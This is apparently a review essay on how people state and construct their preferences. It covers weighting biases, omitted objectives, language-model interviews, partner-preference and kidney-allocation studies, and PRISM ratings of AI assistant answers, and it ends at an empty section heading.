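If people construct their preferences when asked about them, researchers can try to help them do it well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), applied this idea to surveys asking what people would pay to protect the environment. They wanted survey designers to act "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Designers would help people consider each feature and then combine their answers, rather than ask for a single price. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade extended the comparison in 1999, proposing a "building code" for constructing preferences.

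Someone who helps people build a preference has more influence over it than someone who uncovers one they already had. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry about doctors who explain the options and then let the patient decide. If the explanation helps create the patient's preference, the doctor can't claim just to be respecting it. MacLean concludes that doctors must take part more actively and consciously, without dominating the patient.

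Careful questions reduce range insensitivity more than they reduce other distortions. Swing weighting and trade-off questions remove much of it, and Baron and Joshua Greene found that another format reduced it further. They had people choose both amounts themselves, rather than value a fixed improvement. For example, people might choose a rise in taxes and a cut in the purchase of land for national parks that would be equally bad. This forces people to think about quantities, which they neglect when they say that health matters more than money.

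Splitting bias is harder to correct. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could reduce it among students and local residents weighing options for regulating a real lake and river system. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) report in their review, *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, that the bias persisted even though participants were told to avoid it. Some students had treated the task as a calculation and tried to make the numbers add up. Pöyhönen had more success teaching people the method, but the groups were too small to settle the question.

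Some analysts have tried hiding the details until people have weighed the main objectives. But dividing each objective's weight among its parts afterward can create another imbalance, because a broad objective has more parts to share its weight than a narrow one. Marttunen and colleagues' study of 61 real environmental and energy decisions suggests that this happens outside the laboratory. They found no evidence that people generally gave their main objectives equal weights in those decisions, so Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation may not apply to every real decision.

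Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list range insensitivity and splitting among the biases that are hard to correct. They recommend comparing the answers from different methods, but the methods can also be biased. Fischer found that people gave the most important feature more weight when they answered trade-off questions than when they used swing weighting or direct ratings.

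When a person's answers are inconsistent, the analyst can point this out and ask her to resolve it. Baron describes experiments of this kind on health. Suppose someone says that losing one eye is half as bad as going blind, and that going blind is 60% as bad as dying. Losing one eye should then be 30% as bad as dying, but people asked directly often give a different figure. When researchers pointed out the inconsistency and asked participants to adjust their answers, the participants raised no serious objections, and different methods of measuring their values then gave more similar results.

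People's willingness to adjust their answers suggests that they did not hold the original ones very firmly. The new answers could still contain errors that a consistency check can't detect. For example, the tenant who gave the commute more weight when the interviewer split it into journey time, changes and crowding could answer consistently about all three, but still overvalue the commute and choose a home too close to the station.

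## What people leave out when they list what matters to them

A tenant who is asked what matters to her in a flat has to think of the features herself. Psychologists distinguish recall, bringing something to mind unaided, from recognition, knowing it on sight. Someone who leaves washing-up liquid off a shopping list may remember it on seeing it in the shop, but may also buy chocolates they didn't want until they saw them. A list of features could likewise remind the tenant of a concern she had forgotten, or give her a new one.

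### Half the features missing

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) measured how much people leave out. In Study 1, business students imagined choosing their school again and wrote down everything relevant to the decision. They then saw a master list of 28 features, such as location and available electives. They ticked every feature that mattered to them, marked the ones that matched something they had written, and ranked their top ten.

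| Averages per student | Study 1: business school | Study 2: business school | Study 3: summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Features ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked and on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked but only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Students who had missed one or more of their top five | 71% | 79% | not measured |

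Students in Study 1 had listed 7.4 features on average, a few of which matched nothing on the master list. In Study 2, executives on a weekend course ranked their features a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five percent had not listed the feature they ranked first.

The students in Study 3 were looking for internships. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, yet they still missed about half of what mattered to them. Laziness doesn't explain the results well either. If it did, the students in Study 1 who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new features, and they didn't.

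"Half" is a rough figure, because it depends on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The internship list had separate entries for improving a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and getting a full-time offer from the firm. A student who wrote "helps me get a job" and matched it to one of these would seem to have forgotten the other two. But students also matched generously. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same as "helps me make good networking contacts".

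Bond and colleagues conclude that the missed features were almost as important as the listed ones. Their first study supports this less well than the others. Missed features made up 56% of everything the students ticked but only 28% of their top five, so students did tend to recall what mattered most. In Study 2, listed and missed features had similar average ranks (5.1 and 5.8), but these averages cover only features ranked in the top ten, which excludes about half of the missed ones. Study 3 is the fairest comparison because students rated every feature they had ticked. On a nine-point scale, listed features averaged 7.4 and missed ones averaged 6.8.

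Keeney had found something similar at Seagate Software, a new company assembled from about a dozen others, which he began helping in 1995 to work out its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and then sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half.

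This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the student studies provide. The managers approved the combined list as a group rather than each ticking individual items, so some of the objectives an executive "missed" may have been colleagues' concerns that he was willing to accept.

### Did the list create the concern?

If people construct preferences while answering, the master list may have created some of the concerns it seemed to uncover. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous, so they had little reason to tick features for show, and that they would hardly have rated features ticked for show as highly important. In Study 3, the researchers also added two features to the ratings. The chance to mentor other employees, which was not on the master list and which no student had mentioned, averaged 2.9 out of nine. Improving communication skills, which was on the master list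 but which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7.

The ratings show that students didn't approve of every feature they were shown, and that about five days later they still valued the ones they had ticked. They don't show that the students cared about those features before seeing the list. Students had either never seen the two extra features or, in most cases, had declined to tick one of them, so low ratings for those two were likely whether the list revealed concerns or created them. A student who had never thought about prestige might read "gives me pride from landing a prestigious internship", decide that it matters, and sincerely rate it an eight the following week.

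A better test is whether people can find the missing features without seeing them.

### Warnings, categories and examples

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, ran this test with 295 business students, who listed an average of 6.4 features that mattered in an internship. The students could then add more before they saw any master list. Five of the six groups read a warning before this second attempt that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, and that most can think of more.

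| Instruction | Features added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.6 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.8 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.1 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.9 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.9 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.6 | 81% |

Students who only reviewed their lists mostly thought they had finished. Those who read the warning found several more features, which they rated about as important as their original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of nine). This is good evidence that first lists are incomplete, because nobody had shown the students the features they added.

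The ratings are less convincing than the numbers of features. The warning also told students that the features people miss are as important to them as the ones they list, which may have influenced their ratings. Students who had to find nine more may also have invented some. A smaller experiment avoided both problems. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 features of a good dissertation topic, then received a page of headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", without the warning or a target. They added an average of 4.5 features. A week later, the students who had added any rated the additions at 7.3, against 7.7 for their original features.

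Bond and colleagues attribute the omissions to how memory works. People store related ideas together, so thinking of one long-term benefit brings other long-term benefits to mind, but switching to short-term drawbacks takes effort. When the researchers asked students why they had missed features of a poster for their room, 49% of those who gave a usable answer said their thinking had been too narrow, and 36% said they had not thought enough.

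Nisbett and Wilson distrusted self-explanations like these, so the researchers also reanalysed their 2008 data. They sorted each master list into four categories. In one study, students recalled 2.6 features from the category they recalled most from, compared with the 1.8 expected if categories had made no difference. But picking each student's highest category would give an above-average number by luck alone, so the comparison exaggerates how narrowly people think.

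Category names helped less when students saw them at the start. In an experiment with 158 business students, those given headings listed 12.7 features on average and those given a blank page listed 9.2, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 features from the master list. The headings seem to have made the students' answers more specific but not more complete.

Showing students four sample features at the start made them miss more features, 10.8 on average. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. An interviewer who says "for example, the rent or the commute" may therefore keep a tenant from thinking of the neighbours.

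Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. A tenant who forgets to mention daylight will probably still notice that a flat is dark when she visits it, but an agent who chooses for her from the list alone won't take daylight into account.

### Interviews by language models

Few decisions come with a master list of features, but a language model can suggest features for almost any decision. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Others wrote a description of their preferences instead. Everyone then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from what they had said or written.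 The study had 388 participants across all methods.

Interviews made up of yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions on all three topics, although the study was too small to be sure of the difference on the bread topic. People who wrote descriptions also overestimated how much they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

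The better predictions suggest that the interviews recovered preferences people had left out. Li and colleagues also asked people whether the chatbot had raised issues they "hadn't previously considered", and people reported this more for the bread and the email addresses than for the articles. But people could say yes because they had forgotten a concern or because they had never had it before.

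To see whether the interviews changed people's preferences, the researchers compared how often interviewed people and description writers said yes to each test case, and found no shift. This comparison would detect a suggestion in the interviews that pushed most people the same way, but not one that made some people stricter and others more lenient. With 19 to 31 people for each method on each topic, it could also miss small effects.

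In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 proposes ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, before the conversation starts. The system then asks each person to make comparisons, to learn how much weight they give each feature. This method predicted choices between real articles better than GPT-4 did by itself. But the list of features is fixed, so someone who cares most about an eleventh can't add it. Handa and colleagues suggest that later versions could look for new features when the existing ones explain a person's answers poorly.

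A language model asked to fill the gaps may leave out important features too. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared lists of objectives from GPT-4o Mini, a small model that is now old, with six lists that experts had published for organisations and policy makers. They scored each list from one to seven on nine qualities. The model's objectives were easy to understand (a median of 6.25), but its lists scored only 2.75 for completeness and 3 for including only what was essential. For evacuating large buildings, the model produced 20 objectives but left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. Keeney, who had written the expert list, still thought the model's lists were "better than most individuals could create".

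The model's most complete lists were for energy decisions in the US Department of Defense, with scores of 6 and 5.5. The experts had taken their objectives from public documents, which were probably in the model's training data too. A model may therefore leave out less when people have already written about their concerns. *From Weights to Words* (2026) takes a similar approach to individual preferences, prompting a model to imagine "a large, diverse group of people" and list their reasons for choosing each of two options. Such a list should include a tenant's common concerns but may omit her unusual ones, which are the ones an agent couldn't have guessed.

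### Reminders and suggestions

A model can also suggest features that a person never cared about. *LLMREI* (2025) tested chatbots that interview people about the software they need. One chatbot asked whether the software should track stock levels, warn when stock was low "or even manage orders from suppliers". A shop owner may say yes to all three just because they sound useful.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a questioner that drops any feature on which the user reports no strong preference. This lets people decline a suggested feature, but someone who has never thought about real-world examples can still rate their importance four out of five when asked.

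Some people seem to adopt a model's suggestions. *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that explanations of why people might like certain songs helped them put their musical tastes into words. But people sometimes found the system's analysis so persuasive that they accepted it as their own taste without examining it. These are observations from a user study, so they show that a model can plant preferences but not how often this happens.

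Tests on simulated users can't measure whether being asked about a feature gives people a new preference. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), each simulated user has a fixed profile and answers "No Preference" to anything outside it, so the questions can only recover forgotten preferences that were already in the profile.

Asking people questions can also make them less likely to notice what is still missing. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock, each with three stated requirements. An assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke one requirement. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that the person could install herself, as she wished, but that would arrive a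 week too late.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People pointed out only 23% of the faults in the topics the assistant had asked them about, compared with 37% in the topic it had not raised. They had good reason to accept more answers after the questions, since those answers took account of what they had said, but that doesn't explain why they overlooked more faults. A tenant who has just answered a question about her commute may assume that the agent has dealt with everything to do with travel. Zheng and colleagues had prepared all the assistant's answers in advance, so a better model would not necessarily remove the problem.

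A researcher needs evidence from before the interview to tell whether a suggestion reminded someone of an existing concern or gave them a new one. Suppose a tenant agrees with a chatbot that street noise matters to her. If she had already turned down three quiet-looking flats after hearing the traffic, the chatbot probably reminded her of a concern she already had. If she has lived happily on a main road for years, it may have given her the idea. When no such record exists, an interviewer can at least ask for the tenant's own list first, as Simon and Siebert recommend, then warn her that it is probably incomplete before making suggestions. Recording which features the chatbot suggested would also let her reconsider them before an agent acts on them.

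## Whether stated priorities hold over time and predict real choices

Even if a tenant lists everything that matters to her, an agent can use the list only if she still has the same priorities when she sees the flats. Researchers have tested this with choices of romantic partners and consumer products, and by asking people the same moral question again a few days later.

### Speed dating

People think about what they want in a partner far more than about stockings or jam, so we might expect them to know which traits matter to them. *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (Eastwick and Finkel, 2007) tested this with 163 students at speed-dating events, where people go on a series of short dates and then say whom they would like to meet again. Beforehand, the students rated how important looks and earning prospects were in a partner. For a month afterwards, they answered questionnaires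 about their matches and anyone else they were interested in. The researchers measured romantic interest in 17 ways.

In Eastwick and Finkel's study, men said they cared more about looks than women did, and women said they cared more about earning prospects, as in many earlier surveys. But looks affected men's and women's actual interest equally, and so did earning prospects. Students who had said that looks mattered a lot to them were no more drawn to good-looking dates than other students were. Eastwick and Finkel also cite a 2005 speed-dating study by Sheena Iyengar and colleagues, in which correlations between people's stated preferences and their decisions about whom to see again ranged from 0 to 0.17.

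Eastwick and Finkel suggest that the students were reporting common theories about attraction, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. They also suggest that people who are calm can't foresee what will appeal to them when they are emotional. For example, someone chatting with friends may sincerely want a reliable partner, then fall for an unpredictable one. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

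### Ideal partners in 43 countries

Later studies gave conflicting results, partly because researchers disagreed about what counts as a match between an ideal and a partner. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) chose their methods in advance and surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries for *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*. Participants rated how desirable 35 qualities would be in an ideal partner. They then rated their current partner, or the person they most wanted to be with if they were single, on the same qualities and said how they felt about that person.

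The simplest test is whether people feel more strongly about a partner whose profile of qualities resembles their ideal. They did, but this is weak evidence that they know what they in particular want. Nearly everyone wants an honest partner and is happier with one, so a person would seem to match their ideal just by having an honest partner. The researchers therefore subtracted the average answer for each quality. Suppose one woman's answers look like this:

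| | Honest | Ambitious | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her ideal | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Average ideal | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **+2** | **−3** |
| Her partner | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Average partner | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **+1** | **−1** |

Honesty no longer counts towards the match, but two preferences still do. She wants a more ambitious and less religious partner than most people do, and her partner fits both.

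| How the researchers measured the match | Effect on romantic feelings |
|---|---|
| All 35 qualities, uncorrected | 0.37 |
| All 35 qualities, after subtracting averages | 0.19 |
| The same, also allowing for how well the partner fits the average person's ideal | 0.11 |

These effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. An effect of 0.19 means that people whose match was one standard deviation better than average had romantic feelings 0.19 standard deviations stronger than average. So people know something about their own tastes, but much of the effect in the first row comes from tastes that nearly everyone shares.

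Answers about a single quality were much less informative. Averaged over the 35 qualities, people liked a partner 0.27 standard deviations more if the partner had one standard deviation more of the quality. If people's answers reflected their weights, this effect should have been much larger for those who said they especially wanted the quality. It was about 0.31 for people who rated the quality one standard deviation more desirable than average, and about 0.23 for people who rated it one standard deviation less desirable. A study would need about 4,475 people to reliably detect a difference this small. That figure doesn't apply directly to speed-dating studies, where each person judges several others, but small studies could easily have missed a real effect.

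People's answers were most informative for religion, where the effect was about three times the average. For kindness and other qualities that almost everyone wants, the answers revealed almost nothing about how individuals differed.

People might also adjust their ideals to fit the partner they already have. To check this, the researchers asked 1,585 Americans for their ideals and then, about three and a half months later, asked about their partner or the person they most desired. For the 189 people who had started a relationship in between, the corrected match had an effect of 0.24, the same as for people who had been with their partner throughout. This is the study's best evidence that stated ideals predict later feelings. But for the 687 people who were still single, the effect on feelings about the person they most desired was close to zero (0.01). Stated ideals may therefore predict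 how people feel in a relationship better than they predict whom people are drawn to, which would fit the speed-dating results.

The researchers also ranked the 35 qualities by how desirable people said they were and by how strongly they predicted romantic feelings. The two rankings broadly agreed, but people underrated physical attraction. Being "a good lover" was the strongest predictor of romantic feelings but ranked only twelfth in stated desirability, while patience and being a good listener ranked much higher in stated desirability than as predictors. Some of this gap may be a halo effect, since people in love probably rate their partner more generously as a lover, so the ranking by romantic feelings is an imperfect standard for judging what people said.

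### Liking a quality and responding to it

"I want a funny partner" can mean that the speaker likes humour as a quality, or that humour makes the speaker like particular people more. The psychologists Alison Ledgerwood, Paul Eastwick and Leigh Smith drew this distinction in 2018, and Eastwick and colleagues call the second meaning a functional preference.

People can accurately report how much they like a feature in the abstract without knowing how much it affects their liking for actual options. When they think about humour in the abstract, they may imagine a friend who makes them laugh rather than a date who jokes through a serious conversation. A tenant may love the idea of a garden, yet find flats with gardens no more appealing than flats without. If an interviewer asks whether she likes gardens, she can truthfully say yes, but an agent who needs to know how much extra rent to pay for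 one can't rely on that answer.

The distinction explains how a sincere answer can fail to predict a choice, but it also makes it harder to test whether people know what they want, because any failed prediction could mean that the person was reporting an abstract preference. An interviewer can reduce this ambiguity by asking about particular outcomes, such as whether the tenant would pay £50 more for the same flat with a garden.

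### Cameras, laptops and health

Market researchers have had more success asking people about individual features. In their standard method, direct rating, a shopper scores the levels of each feature, such as different amounts of zoom on a camera, and rates how valuable it would be to go from the worst level to the best. Adding up the scores, weighted by these ratings, gives a value for any camera. The main alternative is to infer the weights from judgments of whole products.

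When people rate features directly, they can say that everything is important. Dividing 100 points among the features forces them to choose, but this becomes difficult with ten or more features. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, dealt with both problems by having people rank the features and then divide 100 points between two at a time. Suppose a camera shopper splits the points 80 to 20 between price and zoom, and 50 to 50 between zoom and battery life. Price is then worth four times as much to her as zoom or battery life, so the three weights are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. If she later splits the points 75 to 25 between price and battery life, which implies a ratio of three instead of four, a regression finds the weights that best fit all her answers.

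Twelve features make 66 possible pairs, so a computer picks the questions that should be most informative for each shopper. Netzer and Srinivasan tested the method on cameras with 12 features and laptops with 14. It predicted people's choices between products substantially better than ordinary direct rating did, and better than two methods that also asked people to compare partly described products. In an earlier version of the paper, *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, Srinivasan and Netzer (2007) reported that the method correctly predicted 35% to 52% more of people's top choices in the camera study than the other methods did. If another method was right 40% of the time, a 35% improvement would raise that to 54%.

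This is good evidence that careful questions about individual features can predict choices between described products. But the two rival methods also began with direct ratings, so the test doesn't fully separate asking about features from asking about whole products. The researchers predicted choices they had set aside for checking, rather than purchases in shops. Unlike the study of ideal partners, this test also didn't remove the preferences that people share, such as for low prices.

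Even ordinary direct ratings often predict choices well. In a 1997 study, Srinivasan and a colleague expected that combining these ratings with judgments of whole products would improve predictions. Instead, the ratings alone did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. Netzer and Srinivasan describe the evidence from other such combinations as mixed.

There are several plausible reasons. Someone comparing two laptops on 14 features may look at only three or four, so a statistician inferring weights from her choices learns little about the rest, whereas direct rating gets an answer about every feature. Weights inferred from a few judgments also contain a lot of error, which can cancel out the advantage of observing choices. And as Dawes found, rough weights often predict well enough. These comparisons of methods don't establish how much each reason contributes.

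Health economists can use the same approach to value illnesses. A widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes health by five features, including mobility and pain. Its newer version gives each feature five levels, which makes 3,125 possible states of health, too many for anyone to judge one by one. If a person instead rates the three middle levels of each feature and gives each feature a weight, those 20 answers are enough to place every state between the best and the worst. This method assumes that the features' effects add up, which may not be true if pain is harder to bear for someone who is also depressed. Its results are also harder to test than a prediction about cameras, because people rarely get to choose which illness to have, and many of those answering have to imagine the worst levels.

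### Who should get the kidney?

A prediction can also fail because people change their minds. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, 52 people completed enough choices to be included, and each patient had five features, such as the years of life they would gain and the years they had waited. Six choices appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time.

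On three of the repeated choices, almost everybody agreed about who should get the kidney, and people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On the three choices that divided people, they gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

The 86% figure comes from a way of counting that makes people look consistent. Even someone who tossed a coin every time would give their "usual" answer at least half the time. If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will disagree about 24% of the time, and a researcher who asks her only once has a 14% chance of recording the answer she usually rejects.

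Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions about two days apart. Each patient was described by eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

Carelessness doesn't explain all of this. When Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, they changed their answer less than 2% of the time. On the choices that divided participants, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, which suggests hesitation.

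Both teams also fitted a formula to each person's choices in each session and checked how often formulas from different sessions made the same predictions. Boerstler and colleagues compared the results with those for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule throughout:

| Formulas compared | Predictions that agreed |
|---|---|
| Simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88.6% |
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
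| Different people | 73.4% |

In the first row, formulas fitted to 60 choices by a simulated person disagree fairly often, even though the person's way of choosing never changed. Real people were about nine percentage points less consistent than the simulated person, and their formulas agreed with each other only about six points more often than with other people's. The simulated person followed a simple rule, though, and a more complicated but equally stable way of choosing might be harder to recover.

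Still, the formulas reflected some differences between people. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, a 2024 study that also collected kidney choices over two weeks, found that models of individuals predicted choices better than a model of the whole group did.

### Changing one's mind for good reasons

If a person changes her answer, the first one wasn't necessarily wrong. Someone who has never thought about kidney allocation may work out her view over several sessions, and then her later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been settling on a considered view, or they may have been tired and looking for a quick way through 60 choices. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone.

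The researchers therefore recommend also asking people for their reasons, but their own data give grounds for caution about the answers. After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those whose choices were most stable gave ratings furthest from the weights revealed by their choices, because they used few features but reported using more. The difference between groups was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings of the features instead of ratings. But Harries's doctors also reported using more features than they did, and this mistake means that someone can choose consistently without accurately reporting how they chose.

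The kidney studies did not repeatedly ask people how much weight they gave each feature, so they don't show whether stated weights are more stable than choices. Cash and Oppenheimer tested this with home buyers over a day or two and found that stated weights were more stable.

### Why some predictions succeed

Stated priorities predicted camera shoppers' choices better than speed-daters' choices. Cameras and people differ in many ways that could explain this, and researchers have tested a few of them.

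One possible explanation is that camera shoppers in these studies choose from a description and people on dates do not. The shoppers rate "zoom" and then see "zoom" in a table, but people on a date aren't shown a score for traits such as ambition. Eastwick and colleagues' review of many studies, as described by the University of Texas at Austin (2013), supports this explanation. When people judged potential partners they had never met, such as those in online profiles, looks mattered more to men than to women, as both sexes say. This difference disappeared once people had met face to face. However, the review compares separate studies of different people, and it concerns differences between men and women rather than whether individuals know their own tastes.

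The options at speed-dating events may also be too similar. If everyone at an event is reasonably attractive and successful, those features can't make much difference to anyone's choice. *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices*, by Li, Yong and colleagues, tested this experimentally. According to Arizona State University's *Do men and women really look for different things*, people's choices came closer to their stated ideals once the researchers corrected for the lack of unattractive women and low-status men. So some apparent failures of self-knowledge may have come from the choice of participants.

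How consistently people choose seems to depend less on how many features differ than on whether those features conflict. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, the patients differed on all five features in one of the easy choices and in all three of the hard ones. In Keswani and colleagues' easiest choices, the patients differed on all eight features, but seven favoured the same patient. People were less consistent when the patients differed on only four features, two in favour of each. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in value). None of these studies varied only the number of features, so they can't rule out that the number has some effect.

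Inconsistent choices make it harder to learn how much weight a person gives each feature. If one flat is cheaper, larger and closer to work than another, a tenant will choose it every time, but a letting agent learns nothing from her choice about how she trades rent against distance. To learn that, the agent has to offer her flats she finds almost equally good, and she is most likely to reverse those choices a week later. Asking her about them more than once would help.

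Experience has the least support of these explanations, although it is the most intuitive. Few people have decided who gets a kidney, while most have bought electronics. But the kidney studies included no comparison group of transplant doctors, and in the laboratory, people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no better at reporting how much weight they gave each feature. Experience might still help people who find out how their choices turned out, such as a tenant who chose a flat for its garden and then never used it.

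## What ratings of AI responses show about stated priorities

Settings pages and surveys usually cover qualities of an AI assistant's answers that a reader has to judge, such as helpfulness, rather than features that are easy to count, such as length. The best evidence on whether the priorities people state there predict which answers they like comes from the PRISM dataset.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, participants used sliders to show how important various qualities were to them in an AI model's answers. Most then had about six short conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and participants rated every answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After each conversation, they said what qualities their favourite opening answer had and why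 they had chosen it. What they said correlated only weakly with the importance they had given those qualities in the survey.

People rated almost every quality of an AI response as important. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100, being factual and informative 89, and good writing 87. Only reflecting the person's own values averaged near the middle, at 54. Chen and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis of PRISM therefore mainly used relative priorities, which measure how far a person rated each of seven qualities above or below their own average.

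### Comparing answers to the same message

Some people give high ratings to everything, and some messages invite longer answers than others. To keep such differences from distorting the results, Chen and colleagues compared only answers that the same person had rated in reply to the same message. They had 29,347 answers, from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people. Their formula was roughly:

rating = level for this conversation + (weight₁ × feature₁) + (weight₂ × feature₂) + … + model + position on screen

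The "model" term allows for how much people generally liked the model that wrote the answer. A computer measured twelve features of each text. Seven were meant to match the qualities in the survey, and the survey had not asked about the other five. These were some of the results:

| Feature of the answer | Quality in the survey it was meant to match | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.6 |
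| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | Helpful and relevant | +3.7 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.9 |
| Freedom from cut-off or repetitive text | Well written | +1.6 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safe | +0.05 |

Each figure is the change in rating associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the feature, which is a typical difference between answers to the same message. Length had the strongest association, although PRISM tried to limit its influence by telling the models to use no more than 50 words. The median answer was 57 words. When answers are this short, a longer one may simply have room to say something useful, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer 900 words to 300.

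The table also leaves most of people's reactions unexplained. In a typical conversation, the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers were 52 points apart. The twelve features, the model and the position on screen together accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and the model and position alone accounted for 20%. Since nobody varied the length of the answers experimentally, length may partly stand in for something else that people liked, such as detail.

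### Three ways to measure a quality

If stated priorities are accurate, people who say they care most about factual answers should rate those answers higher than other people do. Testing this requires a measure of how factual each answer is. Chen and colleagues began with the features that a computer could measure in the text. They counted numbers and capitalised words to measure how factual and informative an answer was, and phrases such as "on the other hand" to measure how much it summarised several viewpoints.

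People's stated priorities had little relation to how much the matching text features affected their ratings. When someone's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, a one-standard-deviation increase in the matching feature raised their rating by 0.09 points more on average, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.30). Helpfulness was the clearest exception, since people who called it more important gave more weight to how close an answer was in meaning to their message.

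But many of the text features were poor measures of the qualities. People did not find answers with more numbers and capitalised words noticeably more factual, so a user who wants facts has no reason to favour capitalised words. They also did not find answers with more cautionary phrases safer.

The researchers therefore tried two measures based on what people perceived. The first was a formula that combined all twelve features to predict how participants would judge each quality. With this measure, the extra reward from people who prioritised a quality rose to 0.42 points. The second used participants' average opinion of each model. For example, if people in one half of the sample found Model X more factual than Model Y, the researchers checked whether people in the other half who prioritised factual answers favoured Model X more strongly than their neighbours did. They did, by an average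 of 0.93 points across the seven qualities.

This might have happened just because people with strong priorities were better at recognizing good models. Chen and colleagues tested this by mismatching the qualities, for example comparing people's priority for one quality with models' reputation for another. The average link fell to −0.06, so people's priorities were informative about the particular quality they named.

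The link was strongest for helpfulness and good writing, and weakest for creativity and for reflecting the person's values. The weak result for values is unsurprising, because we can't infer much about whether a model reflects one person's values from whether other people think it reflects theirs.

Even the 0.93 points are small next to the 52 points that typically separated the best answer from the worst. They also concern a model's general reputation, which the researchers derived from people's opinions of the answers they had chosen, not the quality of the answer on the screen. People's stated priorities therefore helped a little to explain which models they liked, but not which countable features they rewarded.

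### Asking for a shorter answer

The survey had no slider for length, but some participants mentioned length in the comments they wrote after a conversation. According to a rule-based search of those comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones.

People's requests for shorter answers matched their ratings. Chen and colleagues estimate that a person who asked for shorter answers in half of her other conversations would rate an answer about 2.5 points higher if it were one standard deviation longer, compared with about 5.6 points for the average person. Requests in earlier conversations also predicted how people weighted length later, so people weren't just describing ratings they had already given. The relative priorities people gave the seven qualities in the survey did not predict how they weighted length.

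Strangely, requests made after a conversation had no detectable link with the ratings at the start of it. One possible reason is that people who picked a long opening answer then had to read more long answers from the same model, and complained about them. The rules used to search for requests were also crude. An independent coder agreed with about three quarters of the requests the rules found, and estimated from a sample that the rules missed about four fifths of all requests.

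This is encouraging for concrete feature queries, but it isn't a fair comparison between concrete and abstract ones. The survey had no question about length, so it was unlikely to show how much people cared about it. A slider for length might have worked as well as the comments did. It might also have worked less well, because people who mention length unprompted probably have stronger views about it than people who are just answering a question.

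### Reasons and halo effects

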